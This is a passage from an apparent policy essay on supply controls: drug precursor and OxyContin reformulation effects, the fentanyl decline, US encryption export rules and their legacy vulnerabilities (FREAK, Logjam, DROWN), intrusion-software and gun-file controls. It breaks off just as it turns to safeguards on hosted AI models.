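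The two companies supplied more than half of the precursors and admissions fell by half, so hardly anyone can have found another source at first. That puts s near 0 in the summer of 1995 and near 1 by the end of 1996, with r close to 1 throughout. These values are rough because admissions don't necessarily fall in proportion to supply. New users know fewer dealers and are more sensitive to price, and they may account for more than their share of hospital visits.

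Producers later changed their method as well. *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*, a study of people who inject opioids, describes how Mexican manufacturers moved to a process that doesn't need cold medicines and yields a purer drug on a larger scale. By 2010 this process supplied most of the methamphetamine in the United States. According to *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization*, American production fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015, but the price of a pure gram fell from $152 in 2007 to $66 in 2015, and purity rose from 56% to 92%. If precursor controls pushed producers into this process, r ended up above 1. But large producers might have adopted it anyway because it was cheaper.

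### A pill that was harder to crush, 2010

OxyContin is a brand of the opioid painkiller oxycodone that releases a large dose slowly over twelve hours. People who crushed the original pill got the whole dose at once. On 5 August 2010 the manufacturer, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the original, and four days later began shipping a version that turns gummy when crushed. Patients who swallowed the pill whole still got the same drug at the same price, while misuse fell by as much as 40%. Although a company rather than a government made this change, few controls have affected so many misusers while burdening legitimate users so little.

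No other company could supply the old pill. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) point out in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* that this lets researchers distinguish users' responses from those of rival suppliers, which is rarely possible in drug markets.

States were also closing pill mills and introducing prescription databases around 2010, so a simple before-and-after comparison could not isolate the effect of the new pill. Alpert and colleagues instead compared states by how much OxyContin misuse people had reported in surveys from 2004 to 2008, because the new pill could change behaviour only where people had been misusing the old one. Before 2010, a state's OxyContin misuse was almost unrelated to its heroin deaths, but from 2011 heroin deaths rose fastest in the states where misuse had been highest.

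Each additional percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse in a state was associated with a 0.8-point fall in misuse and 2.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people by 2013. That works out to 3.1 extra heroin deaths per 100,000 for each percentage point by which misuse fell. A full percentage point is a large change, since only about 0.6% of people misused OxyContin in a year. The result held when Alpert and colleagues left out Florida, which was cracking down hard on pill mills. Misuse of painkillers in general did not predict a rise in heroin deaths.

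The article estimates that the new pill explains as much as 80% of the growth in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013. Deaths rose by 101%, while the model predicts a rise of 21% if nobody had misused OxyContin. Every state had some misuse, so the prediction is an extrapolation. The article also describes the same increase as threefold elsewhere. If the rate really tripled from 1.0 per 100,000, the 1.1 extra deaths per 100,000 that the model attributes to the new pill in 2013 would explain only a little over half of the growth.

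The timing of the rise in heroin deaths supports the view that the new pill was the main cause, though some researchers doubt this because deaths had begun to creep up in 2007. Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, searched monthly data for breaks in the trend without assuming a date. They found that oxycodone shipments stopped growing in August 2010 and heroin deaths began to climb in September. None of the seven other opioids that the DEA tracks showed a similar downturn. Heroin deaths rose most in states with both high oxycodone consumption and an established heroin market, where switching was easiest.

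Neither study found a fall in total deaths. Evans and colleagues conclude that a heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented. Deaths from prescription opioids had been rising quickly and then levelled off, so the number prevented depends on how long the rise would otherwise have continued. Alpert and colleagues' estimates for all overdoses are too imprecise to rule out a modest rise or fall.

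In the short run, then, s·r was about 1. Alpert and colleagues cite a survey of 153 OxyContin users in treatment that gives some idea of s and r separately. A third said they had replaced OxyContin with other drugs, mostly heroin, and only 3% had stopped using drugs. Most of the others presumably kept taking OxyContin, in which case the new pill hadn't blocked them. Among those it did block, about nine in ten substituted, so s would be about 0.9 and r about 1.1. But a survey of treatment patients misses people who quit without help, so the true s is probably lower and r higher, which fits with heroin being the more lethal drug.

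### OxyContin after seven years

In *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, Powell and Pacula (2020) extended the comparison to 2017, by which time illicit fentanyl was killing more people than heroin. By then, total overdose deaths had risen clearly faster in the states where OxyContin misuse had been common. They estimate that the reformulated pill raised the national overdose death rate by 1.7 per 100,000 in 2013 and by 11.6 in 2017, or about 38,000 deaths in 2017, more than half of that year's total.

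Their explanation is that people who switched to heroin enlarged the illegal market, and dealers met the extra demand by adding fentanyl as a cheap filler. Cocaine deaths also rose in the more exposed states, but mainly among people who had also taken a synthetic opioid. If this is right, s·r was far above 1 in the long run. The formula also understates the damage because it counts only harm from misusers whom the control blocked, which excludes harm to cocaine users who unknowingly took fentanyl.

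The 2017 estimate deserves much less confidence than the short-run results. It again extrapolates to a country without OxyContin misuse, and it assumes that nothing else after 2010 affected the exposed states differently. Fentanyl spread across the United States from east to west, perhaps for reasons largely unrelated to OxyContin. Powell and Pacula show that misuse varied a lot even between neighbouring states, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

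The new pill might still have done good by keeping people from starting, a possibility Alpert raised in an American Economic Association article. Powell and Pacula looked for this effect in the number of people entering opioid treatment for the first time, but that number rose faster in the exposed states. But a benefit could take longer than seven years to appear, because many people who die of an overdose have used opioids for a decade or more.

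### The fall in fentanyl deaths since 2023

American overdose deaths began to fall sharply in mid-2023. Liu (2026), in *China’s Role in America’s Fentanyl Crisis*, testimony to Congress, gives the official counts, and subtracting one from another shows which deaths fell:

| Deaths involving | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic opioids, mostly fentanyl | 72,776 | 47,735 | 38,084 |
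| Other opioids only | 6,582 | 6,310 | 6,480 |
| No opioid | 25,649 | 25,339 | 25,409 |
| All overdoses | 105,007 | 79,384 | 69,973 |

U.S. overdose deaths have continued to fall, though more slowly. Jennings (2026), in *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, reports that they fell 12% in the year to March 2026 but rose in 430 counties.

In January 2026 Vangelov, Humphreys and colleagues suggested in *Did the illicit fentanyl trade experience a supply shock?* that a major disruption of the fentanyl trade, possibly tied to Chinese government action, had sharply reduced deaths. Their evidence comes from several places:

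- The DEA's figures for the purity of fentanyl powder fell from about 25% in mid-2023 to 11% by the end of 2024.
- American authorities seized less fentanyl. Alone, this could mean that officers were finding a smaller share of it, but then purity would have had no reason to fall.
- On Reddit's fentanyl forum, use of the word "drought" rose 10 to 15 times in 2023, according to EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews.
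- Deaths in Canada fell at about the same time, although the two countries have very different drug policies, as a University of Maryland announcement of the study points out.

Reuter and Caulkins, who had been cautious about the precursor rules of the 1990s, co-wrote this study. According to EMS1, Reuter thinks demand for fentanyl probably didn't fall, because its price hasn't fallen. If a bag costs the same but contains less than half as much fentanyl, the price of the fentanyl has more than doubled. He also thinks naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, can't account for such a large fall in deaths.

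The table partly supports him. Naloxone works on any opioid, yet deaths involving only other opioids barely changed. But programmes mostly give naloxone to people who use street drugs, so it may do little for someone who takes too many prescribed pills alone at home.

Urine tests offer some evidence that doesn't depend on the police. *Decreasing fentanyl concentrations in urinalysis results for methadone treatment admissions* reports that fentanyl levels in people entering a Chicago treatment programme fell each year from 2023 to 2025, while levels of morphine, which mostly came from heroin, stayed the same. The data cover only one programme, and fentanyl levels may have fallen because people chose to take less.

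### The case against a single shock

The most detailed reply is by Dasgupta, Sibley and colleagues (2026), in *Fentanyl purity and overdose decline*. If purity drives deaths, deaths should rise when purity rises as well as fall when it falls. They compared the DEA's national purity figures with monthly fentanyl deaths per 100,000 people in each region:

| | July 2022 | September 2023 | September 2024 |
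|---|---|---|---|
| Purity of powder | 12.8% | 25.8% | 11.2% |
| Deaths in the Northeast | 2.46 | 1.96 | 1.07 |
| Deaths in the Midwest | 2.93 | 1.60 | 0.83 |
| Deaths in the South | 1.86 | 1.58 | 0.83 |
| Deaths in the West | 1.55 | 1.69 | 0.91 |

Purity doubled in the first period, but deaths fell everywhere except the West. When purity fell in the second period, deaths fell by 44% to 49% in every region.

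Two series that both decline will correlate even if neither affects the other. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore removed the predictable part of each series and checked whether unexpected changes in purity went with unexpected changes in deaths. They found a significant link in the Northeast and Midwest while purity was falling, but none in any region while it was rising. They also showed that overdose deaths had a correlation of 0.63 with inflation and −0.73 with consumer sentiment, both stronger than the 0.37 that Vangelov and colleagues had reported for purity. Inflation is not thought to cause overdose deaths, so a correlation of 0.37 is weak evidence that purity does.

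Their other main criticism concerns the purity figures. In 2023 and 2024 the DEA concentrated on testing wholesale seizures, which are purer than what people buy on the street, so the peak of 25.8% may partly reflect the choice of samples. But this criticism weakens their own regional test. If purity didn't really double, there was no reason to expect deaths to rise, and the fact that they didn't is not evidence against a link. With only 12 to 15 months in each period, the test could also easily miss a real effect.

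Comparing the table's first and last columns avoids the doubtful peak. Purity was about the same in September 2024 as in July 2022, yet deaths were 41% lower in the West and 72% lower in the Midwest. Either something other than purity prevented many deaths, or the purity figures are too unreliable to use. Toronto's figures also suggest another cause, because deaths there peaked around the start of 2021 but purity stayed high until early 2024.

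Dasgupta and colleagues list the alternatives to a supply shock: fewer people starting on opioids, ageing users, a shift from injecting to smoking, sedatives mixed into the fentanyl, better treatment, wider use of naloxone, and a general recovery after the pandemic. Dasgupta (2026), in *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, draws parallels with COVID and homicide. A general recovery should have helped cocaine and methamphetamine users too, but the number of deaths not involving opioids stayed flat. The explanations specific to fentanyl users are consistent with that flat count, but they would normally work gradually, and deaths fell by nearly half in all four regions within a year. A supply shock on top of an earlier and slower decline would fit most of this evidence.

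China's part in the fall in deaths is much less certain, despite headlines such as Axios' *China's fentanyl crackdown led to a stunning drop in U.S. overdoses*. According to Liu, Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023, their governments then resumed cooperation on drugs, and Chinese controls took effect on three fentanyl precursors in September 2024 and on two more in July 2025. Deaths had begun to fall before any of this. China could have started the fall only if it acted against particular companies before it had formal controls, or if companies became wary on their own after American prosecutors charged three Chinese chemical firms in June 2023. The later controls may have prolonged the fall.

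Filter's *The Problem With Crediting the Drop in Fentanyl OD to Supply Reduction* objects that weaker fentanyl does not mean less fentanyl, and that Reddit users aren't typical. It also argues that disruptions usually lead to new harms that cancel the benefit, such as medetomidine, a sedative that now complicates overdose treatment. INPUD's *Beyond the “fentanyl drought”*, from a network of people who use drugs, also disputes that less fentanyl is a simple route to a safer market. So far the new harms do not show up as deaths. If users had moved to another deadly drug, deaths would have risen in the other rows of the first table, and they have not. If there was a supply shock, s·r was therefore well below 1, perhaps because most people kept buying from the same dealers and got a weaker product.

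### How long a shock lasts

The possible size of a supply shock depends largely on how concentrated the supply is. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable* reports that a newspaper investigation found only nine factories worldwide that made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, so losing access to one or two mattered a great deal. The retail limits on cold tablets instead affected many small meth cooks, and Dobkin and colleagues could not detect a change in drug use. Vangelov and colleagues also count it as an advantage that acting on a few factories or wholesalers avoids mass arrests of street dealers.

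How long a shock lasts, however, depends less on how concentrated supply is than on how hard it is for new suppliers to enter, and higher prices give them a reason to try. In 1995 new suppliers needed about four months to bring the price down. For fentanyl, NSDPI's *Precursors, Ports, and Pills* (2026) finds that few companies supply the precursors and most high-risk shipments come from China. India ships less in total, but a higher share of its shipments is relevant to fentanyl, which makes it an obvious second source. Petruželka and Barták's account of the Czech experience suggests that new suppliers may also be worse than those they replace.

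Fentanyl deaths were still falling nearly three years after the decline began, far longer than the 1995 shock lasted. The lost precursors may be unusually hard to replace, or the supply shock may have faded some time ago and slower changes may have kept deaths falling since.

Dependence keeps demand up when supply shrinks. Someone who would be sick by evening without an opioid will pay more or take something else, while an occasional user may do neither. That is why heroin's availability in 2010 mattered so much. Treatment can reduce s directly, since a patient on methadone or buprenorphine doesn't need a substitute from a dealer. But people don't necessarily seek treatment during a shortage, and in 1995 admissions fell.

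Even a temporary fall can save many lives. Deaths involving synthetic opioids were about 25,000 below the 2023 level in 2024 and 35,000 below it in 2025. If a supply shock caused only a third of this reduction, it saved about 20,000 people, most of whom will not die as soon as supply recovers. Reuter told Filter that the Australian heroin shortage of 2000 also brought substantial benefits, although methamphetamine use rose immediately afterwards.

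The end of a shortage is also dangerous. Regular users can survive doses of fentanyl that would kill other people, but they lose this tolerance when they take less. In experiments that Dasgupta and colleagues cite, it took about four times the concentration of fentanyl to slow breathing by the same amount in people with a tolerance as in people without one. If powder of the old strength returned suddenly, someone who had grown used to the weaker kind could die from what was once an ordinary dose.

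## Controlling what can be copied: cryptography exports

Anyone with one copy of a piece of software can make a million more for almost nothing. The American export rules on encryption were a long attempt to control a good that can be copied this easily, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that critics of export controls on AI cite them as a cautionary tale.

### What an exporter had to do

The State Department, which licensed most encryption exports until the end of 1996, took advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications. To get a product off the Munitions List, which also covered tanks and missiles, an exporter had to persuade the department to move it to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains why companies wanted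 to be on the second list:

| | Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit for a decision | None | 120 days |
| Grounds for refusal | Very general, such as the national interest | Specific, such as likely diversion to a barred country |
| Equivalent products sold abroad | Officials may ignore them | Officials must consider them |
| Review by a judge | No | Yes |

A munitions licence also named the customer. Diffie and Landau (2005) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that this was awkward for software companies, which often sold through resellers who didn't know who the final buyers were or wouldn't say.

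Companies could get a product off the Munitions List most quickly by weakening its encryption. Mass-market software with approved 40-bit ciphers qualified automatically if it passed a simple test, in which the State Department sent the company some data and a key, the company encrypted the data, and officials checked the result. The National Research Council's committee could find no analysis behind the 40-bit figure and thought it was most likely a political compromise.

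A second limit applied to public-key cryptography, which two computers that have never been in contact use to agree on a secret key before encrypting data. Exportable software could use public keys of at most 512 bits for this step. Public keys have to be much longer than secret keys because an attacker can exploit their mathematical structure instead of trying every possible key.

The export controls made exceptions for banks, which could get strong encryption for money transactions, and for American companies, which could usually get a licence to use it in their foreign offices. They also exempted products that only verified a user's identity. But many companies didn't know about the exemptions or didn't trust them. Most sites that distributed Kerberos, a program that checks who is logging in to a network, removed all its encryption code to be safe, which made it harder to use even for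 verifying identity.

The NSA said it usually decided within a few weeks of a formal application, but companies counted from their first conversation with the agency, which could be much earlier. One company wanted to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts said approval would be a formality, but it was still waiting more than a year later. Another company had a break-in at a customer support office in China, where intruders apparently copied computer files. The rules had made it hard to install encryption there because the site belonged to a Chinese company.

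### Weaker products at home

Americans could legally buy encryption of any strength, but they often got the export version. In the mid-1990s Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold a boxed version with strong encryption in the United States and Canada. Its downloadable version used weak encryption because foreigners could download it too, and far more Americans had that version because it was so convenient. Microsoft shipped worldwide a version of its Windows NT operating system with a 40-bit encryption module. American customers could replace the module, but the National Research Council expected that many wouldn't bother.

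American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, so most of them sold a single product designed to pass the export review. They could write a second version with longer keys fairly cheaply, but marketing, supporting and maintaining two versions for years cost much more. Small companies without lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out altogether.

### PGP, Clipper and Bernstein

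In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann gave away Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without explanation.

By then MIT Press had also published PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that computers could easily scan, and the government didn't try to stop it. In 1994 the State Department had likewise ruled that anyone could export a cryptography textbook, but that a floppy disk containing the source code printed in it was a munition. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages to produce a legal foreign copy of a later version of PGP.

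The government also sought a way to read strongly encrypted communications. A 1992 FBI report, quoted in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, warned that unregulated cryptography would create "an electronic sanctuary for conducting criminal activities". In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key. Under an arrangement called key escrow, two federal agencies would each keep half of every chip's key and release the halves to investigators who had legal authority to listen.

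The Clipper system depended on each chip sending a block of data that identified it to investigators. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge this block. The receiving chip checked it only against a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a computer needed well under an hour to find a false block that passed. The user could then send strongly encrypted messages that the government couldn't read. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) calls this the final blow to Clipper. Companies and civil liberties groups already broadly opposed it, and few people had wanted to buy a telephone with a government key in it.

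Daniel Bernstein challenged the export rules in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code online. He argued that code is speech and that requiring a licence to publish it violated the First Amendment. A district court agreed, as did a federal appeals court panel in 1999.

The case did not settle the question, though people often cite it as if it had. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the government's reasons for restricting it were good enough. The Supreme Court has never decided whether export controls on source code are constitutional.

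### From the 1996 report to the rules of 2000

Congress had asked the National Research Council to study cryptography policy. The council's committee concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. It recommended letting companies easily export products with the 56-bit standard cipher, and relaxing the other controls gradually without abolishing them. Opponents of the controls had expected the committee to side with the administration, because thirteen of its sixteen members received security clearances and several had served in government. The members with clearances also said that the public could debate the policy sensibly without the classified information.

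The administration moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, but companies gained less from this than the table above suggests. Under the president's order, officials didn't have to consider foreign availability for encryption. Diffie and Landau note that the staff who handled the licences also moved from the State Department, which made companies suspect that little would change.

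For the next two years the government let companies export 56-bit products only if they promised to develop "key recovery", a commercial version of key escrow in which somebody holds a spare key. By the time it dropped this condition in 1998, customers around the world wanted 128-bit keys, which cost no more to use.

In 1999 a bill to remove most of the controls passed all five House committees that considered it. That September, before the full House voted, Vice President Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself, which let it keep the power to change them back. The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. Companies could sell retail products with keys of any length after a single government review, and could ship them if they had heard nothing within 30 days. Anyone posting freely available source code only had to notify the government. The Bureau of Export Administration's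 *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) explains that officials kept a licensing process so they could still review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments, armed forces and countries of concern. Six months after the new rules took effect, the European Union having freed trade in encryption among its members and close partners, the US dropped the licences for those countries too and let companies ship there without waiting for the review.

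### Estimates of lost sales

American companies said the rules cost them billions of dollars in sales. Most of the estimates came from their trade associations:

| Estimate by | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Survey cited by the Software Publishers Association | $160 million in 1993 | Known losses |
| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | Revenue "at risk" in 1993 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion in 2000 | Possible losses on encryption products |
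| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion in 2000 | Possible losses on the computer systems sold with them |
| Economic Strategy Institute | $35–96 billion over five years | Direct and indirect losses |

The range is so wide partly because it is hard to say what counts as a lost sale. If a foreign customer never invited an American company to bid, the reason might have been the export rules or the price. Few people bought a word processor for its encryption, but a customer who insisted on encryption might reject a word processor without it, and the seller would then lose the full price of the product. The National Research Council couldn't determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, but it considered even the lowest plausible figure, a few hundred million dollars a year, large enough to matter and likely to grow.

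The Economic Strategy Institute's 1998 study was supposed to be more independent. *White House encryption strategy would cost $35B* (Gillogly, 1998) reports that the study's main author called it the first systematic calculation from outside the high-tech industry. It included indirect losses, which were real but which nobody had a good way to measure, such as those of companies that kept expensive private networks because they didn't trust cheaper ones.

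McCullagh's (1998) *Economic Strategy Institute puts price tag on crypto-regs* gives some reason to doubt the totals. Adding a key escrow system raised the institute's upper estimate from $96 billion to $140 billion over five years, an increase of nearly $9 billion a year, but the Congressional Budget Office had estimated that requiring key escrow would cost consumers $200 million to $2 billion a year. Most of the institute's total also seems to come from later years, because FreedomWorks' *Three Simple Steps Toward a Sound Encryption Policy* gives the institute's estimate for 1999 as only $2.8–9.8 billion. The government lifted most of the controls at the start of 2000, so most of the predicted losses could not have happened.

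Lost sales also overstate the loss to the economy. *Export Controls* (Elwell, 2000) explains that the programmers and capital behind a lost export produce something else instead, though less profitably. Based on studies of other trade restrictions, Elwell estimates that the economy loses 5% to 35% of the value of the lost sales. The $3–6 billion estimate for encryption products would then mean a loss of $150 million to $2.1 billion a year. Elwell also cites an estimate that all American export controls together cost $10–40 billion in sales in 1995. The $30–60 billion estimate for systems with encryption is hard to believe by comparison, even though it is for five years later, because it covers only one kind of product.

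None of these figures includes the harm to users whose weakly encrypted data somebody stole.

### Foreign products

The controls may have had little effect on who could get strong encryption if foreign companies were already selling it. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit standard. Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the survey.

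The researchers posted requests for information to internet mailing lists and searched the web, trade magazines and buyers' guides. This is a reasonable way to show that products exist, but a longer search will find more of them, so the count may have grown partly because the researchers kept searching. The survey also didn't measure sales, and it counted a program with ten users the same as one with ten million.

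The quality of foreign products is another difficulty. Hoffman and colleagues judged them about as good as American ones on average. The National Research Council's committee had looked at brochures and manuals from an earlier round of the same survey and found elementary mistakes. One British product accepted a key of a single character. But American products weren't necessarily better. A magazine reviewer with no special skill in cryptography had opened files protected by four of eight popular American programs in under two hours.

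Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, was the best example of a foreign competitor. It sold German banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers, and within a few years it had half of the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue, so the controls had cost American companies much more than encryption sales. But Brokat became insolvent in 2001, so the advantage did not last.

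### FREAK, Logjam and DROWN

Some of the harm came fifteen years after the rules changed. In the 1990s, an American website that wanted foreign customers had to accept connections from browsers with export-grade encryption. Website software therefore supported both weak and strong ciphers, and the browser and server chose one at the start of each connection. After 2000 hardly anyone needed the weak ciphers, but developers left them in because removing them might have cut off a few old machines. Keeping them seemed harmless because modern browsers always requested stronger ones.

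In 2015 and 2016 researchers published three attacks that exploited this leftover code. They also scanned the internet for servers using HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, to see how many were vulnerable:

| Attack | Published | Weakness | All HTTPS servers | Servers with certificates that browsers trust | Top million websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK | March 2015 | 512-bit RSA keys | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
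| Logjam | May 2015 | 512-bit Diffie–Hellman numbers | Not given | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN | March 2016 | 40-bit ciphers in a 1995 protocol | 33% | 22% | 25% |

In the FREAK attack, the attacker sits between the browser and the server, for example by controlling a wireless network. When the browser asks for strong encryption, the attacker changes the request to export-grade encryption, and the server sends back a 512-bit public key. The browser should reject this key because it never asked for export-grade encryption, but a bug made several major browsers accept it. The attacker then works out the matching private key, which took the researchers about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. Many servers kept using the same weak key until they were restarted, so the attacker could do the calculation once and then read traffic for days. The vulnerable sites included the NSA's public website.

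The Logjam attack didn't need a bug in the browser. The server signed its 512-bit numbers, but the signature didn't cover the choice of cipher, so the browser couldn't tell that an attacker had requested export-grade encryption. Most vulnerable servers also shared the same 512-bit prime. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break a connection in a minute or two.

DROWN worked even against browsers that supported no weak ciphers. The attacker recorded modern connections to a server and sent altered pieces of them to any machine that had the same private key and still accepted the 1995 protocol, such as a mail server. That machine's replies used 40-bit encryption. By breaking that encryption, the attacker gradually learned enough to decrypt about one in a thousand of the recorded connections, for about $440 of rented computing. About half the vulnerable servers had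 the old protocol switched off and were exposed only because another machine shared their key.

These percentages show how many servers an attacker could have targeted, and nobody has publicly tied a theft to any of the three attacks. The export rules were also not the only cause. Programmers had fifteen years to delete the weak ciphers, and the browser bugs and shared keys were programmers' mistakes too. But the software included those ciphers because of the rules, and at least a quarter of the web's encrypted servers still accepted them long after any intelligence benefit had gone.

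### Did the controls fail?

Kehl and colleagues reach the usual verdict that the controls damaged business and privacy, with little evidence that they achieved their aims. In a 1998 paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Wolfe, who taught computer security in New Zealand, called the controls almost irrelevant outside the United States because anyone could download the source code of strong ciphers for free.

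Diffie and Landau wanted the export controls on cryptography gone. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography, and both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker with many foreign customers. They nevertheless argue that the controls were remarkably effective at reducing the use of cryptography, in the United States as well as abroad, and that the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years.

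Their argument depends on how intelligence agencies intercept messages. An interception system scans huge numbers of messages and must select which to record within a fraction of a second. If hardly anyone uses encryption, an encrypted message stands out and the system can save it. If even a few percent of the world's messages are encrypted, the system can't sort them by content, and there are too many to save. Even 40-bit encryption would have this effect. So this kind of surveillance depends much less on whether a determined person can find a strong cipher than on whether ordinary software encrypts everything automatically.

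Officials seem to have had this in mind. Senior intelligence officials recognised that their ability to intercept messages would decline in the long run, and the National Research Council concluded that one main purpose of the controls was to delay the spread of strong cryptography. The FBI told the Council's committee that the controls had quite possibly reduced how much encryption Americans bought and slowed its spread among them. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* adds that the Clinton administration used export rules to influence what Americans could buy, since it had no power over domestic sales and most companies didn't want to make separate products for export and the domestic market. GILC's *Cryptography and Liberty 1999*, a survey by a coalition of civil liberties groups that opposed the rules, also described export controls as the most powerful obstacle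 to the spread of encryption.

The controls' share of the delay is harder to estimate. Before the 1990s few civilians wanted encryption, so Diffie and Landau's forty years of success include decades when the policy had little to prevent. They also name two other obstacles. Encryption is hard to build into a communication system, and it brings little benefit until nearly everyone has it. Encryption still spread slowly after 2000, when the export rules were gone, which suggests that these obstacles were large and that the rules had not been the main one. As late as the end of 2015, Firefox users loaded fewer than half their web pages over an encrypted connection. The share rose rapidly only after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance had alarmed companies and a charity had begun to issue free website certificates. The rules probably delayed encryption by default by several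 years, though some of that delay may have continued after 2000 because so many systems had been built without it.

The controls were much less effective against determined users. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and a criminal could download PGP. In the earlier formula, s and r were both close to 1 for these users. From 1993 the government increasingly justified its policy by pointing to terrorists and drug dealers. Stopping them became the most publicized aim of the controls, but it was also the hardest to achieve, because such people had good reason to look for an alternative.

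It is unknown whether the export rules did more good than harm, because the value of the intelligence is secret. The harm was clearly growing by the late 1990s, as people began to bank and shop online. The rules also harmed the government, because it wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software and the rules discouraged companies from making that software secure.

### The rules that remain

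Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's control list, with thresholds of 56 bits for ordinary keys and 512 bits for RSA. Nearly all modern products exceed both, but most qualify for an exception. Companies classify ordinary products themselves and in some cases send the government a short annual report. Network infrastructure, code-breaking tools and some other sensitive products need a government review, with a 30-day wait, and some also require sales reports twice a year. Since 2021, people who publish source code online have had to notify the government only if the cryptography is non-standard.

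Companies still need a licence for sales to embargoed countries and for some sales to foreign governments. In 2014 Wind River Systems, a subsidiary of Intel, agreed to pay $750,000 for selling encryption software to government customers in China, Russia and elsewhere without the required licences. Most companies, though, now spend only a few hours on paperwork, and almost every customer can get the software.

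### Intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement also agreed to restrict exports of systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", and of the technology for developing such software. They defined intrusion software as software that evades a computer's defences and then either takes data or makes the computer run outside instructions. European companies had been selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents and journalists.

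This description fits spyware, but it also fits much of what defenders do. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes code to prove that an attacker could use it, then sends the code to the company that can fix the flaw. If the company is abroad, sending the code is an export. Defenders responding to an attack also share samples and techniques across borders within hours, but a licence can take weeks.

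When the Commerce Department proposed a strict version of the rule in May 2015, security companies and researchers sent hundreds of objections. That autumn Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan because of the legal complications. The department dropped its draft, and the US went back to the other Wassenaar members to renegotiate. In 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose a flaw or respond to an attack. The American rule that took effect in March 2022 includes these exemptions and an exception for most other exports, but it requires a licence for many sales to governments such as China's and Russia's.

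The exemption for defenders depends on the purpose of an exchange, because defenders and attackers may share identical code. This rule is easier to administer than it sounds, since researchers usually report flaws to the company that made the product, though someone could still disguise a sale as a disclosure.

The effect on spyware is less clear. In 2016, Italy withdrew the general export licence of Hacking Team, one of the companies that had prompted the rule. But a licence requirement only stops sales that the exporting government wants to stop. Israel, which isn't a Wassenaar member but follows its lists, licensed NSO Group to sell its Pegasus spyware to governments, and several of them used it against journalists. The United States responded in 2021 by restricting NSO's access to American technology.

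### Gun design files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company founded by the activist Cody Wilson, posted files online for 3D-printing a plastic pistol. Within days the State Department ordered the company to take them down, on the grounds that posting them amounted to exporting a munition without a licence. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and other websites had copies.

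Wilson sued, making much the same argument as Bernstein. In 2016 an appeals court refused to let the company publish while the case continued. It held that publication could permanently harm national security, whereas the company's loss would be temporary if it won. The court avoided deciding whether the files were protected speech. In 2018 the government unexpectedly settled, agreeing to allow publication and to pay nearly $40,000. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement. Wilson then sold the files to Americans by post, since the export rules don't cover sales within the country.

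In 2020 the government moved most civilian guns from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, as it had done with encryption. The Commerce Department kept a rule that anyone posting a file online needs a licence if a 3D printer or machine tool can use the file directly to make a gun's frame or receiver. A court order delayed the transfer of these files until 2021, when an appeals court ruled that Congress had not given judges the power to review it. The rule resembles the old distinction between the cryptography textbook and the floppy disk, because people can still freely publish a drawing or written description of the same part.

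The control probably makes gun files a little harder for a casual user to find, and it gives American companies a reason not to host them. Anyone who searches seriously can still get them. The designer of the FGC-9, a semi-automatic gun that people can build without any regulated parts, lived in Germany and released the files online in 2020. Police have since found the gun in raids across Europe, and rebels in Myanmar have acquired it.

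## Restrictions now placed on AI models

The strongest American AI models are hosted, so customers never receive a copy, whereas anyone can copy a gun design file or an encryption program. Hosting also lets a company offer one model under different rules to different people. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, are the same model. Fable is on general sale and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards in these areas, and Anthropic provides it only to users it has vetted.

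### Filters on the public models

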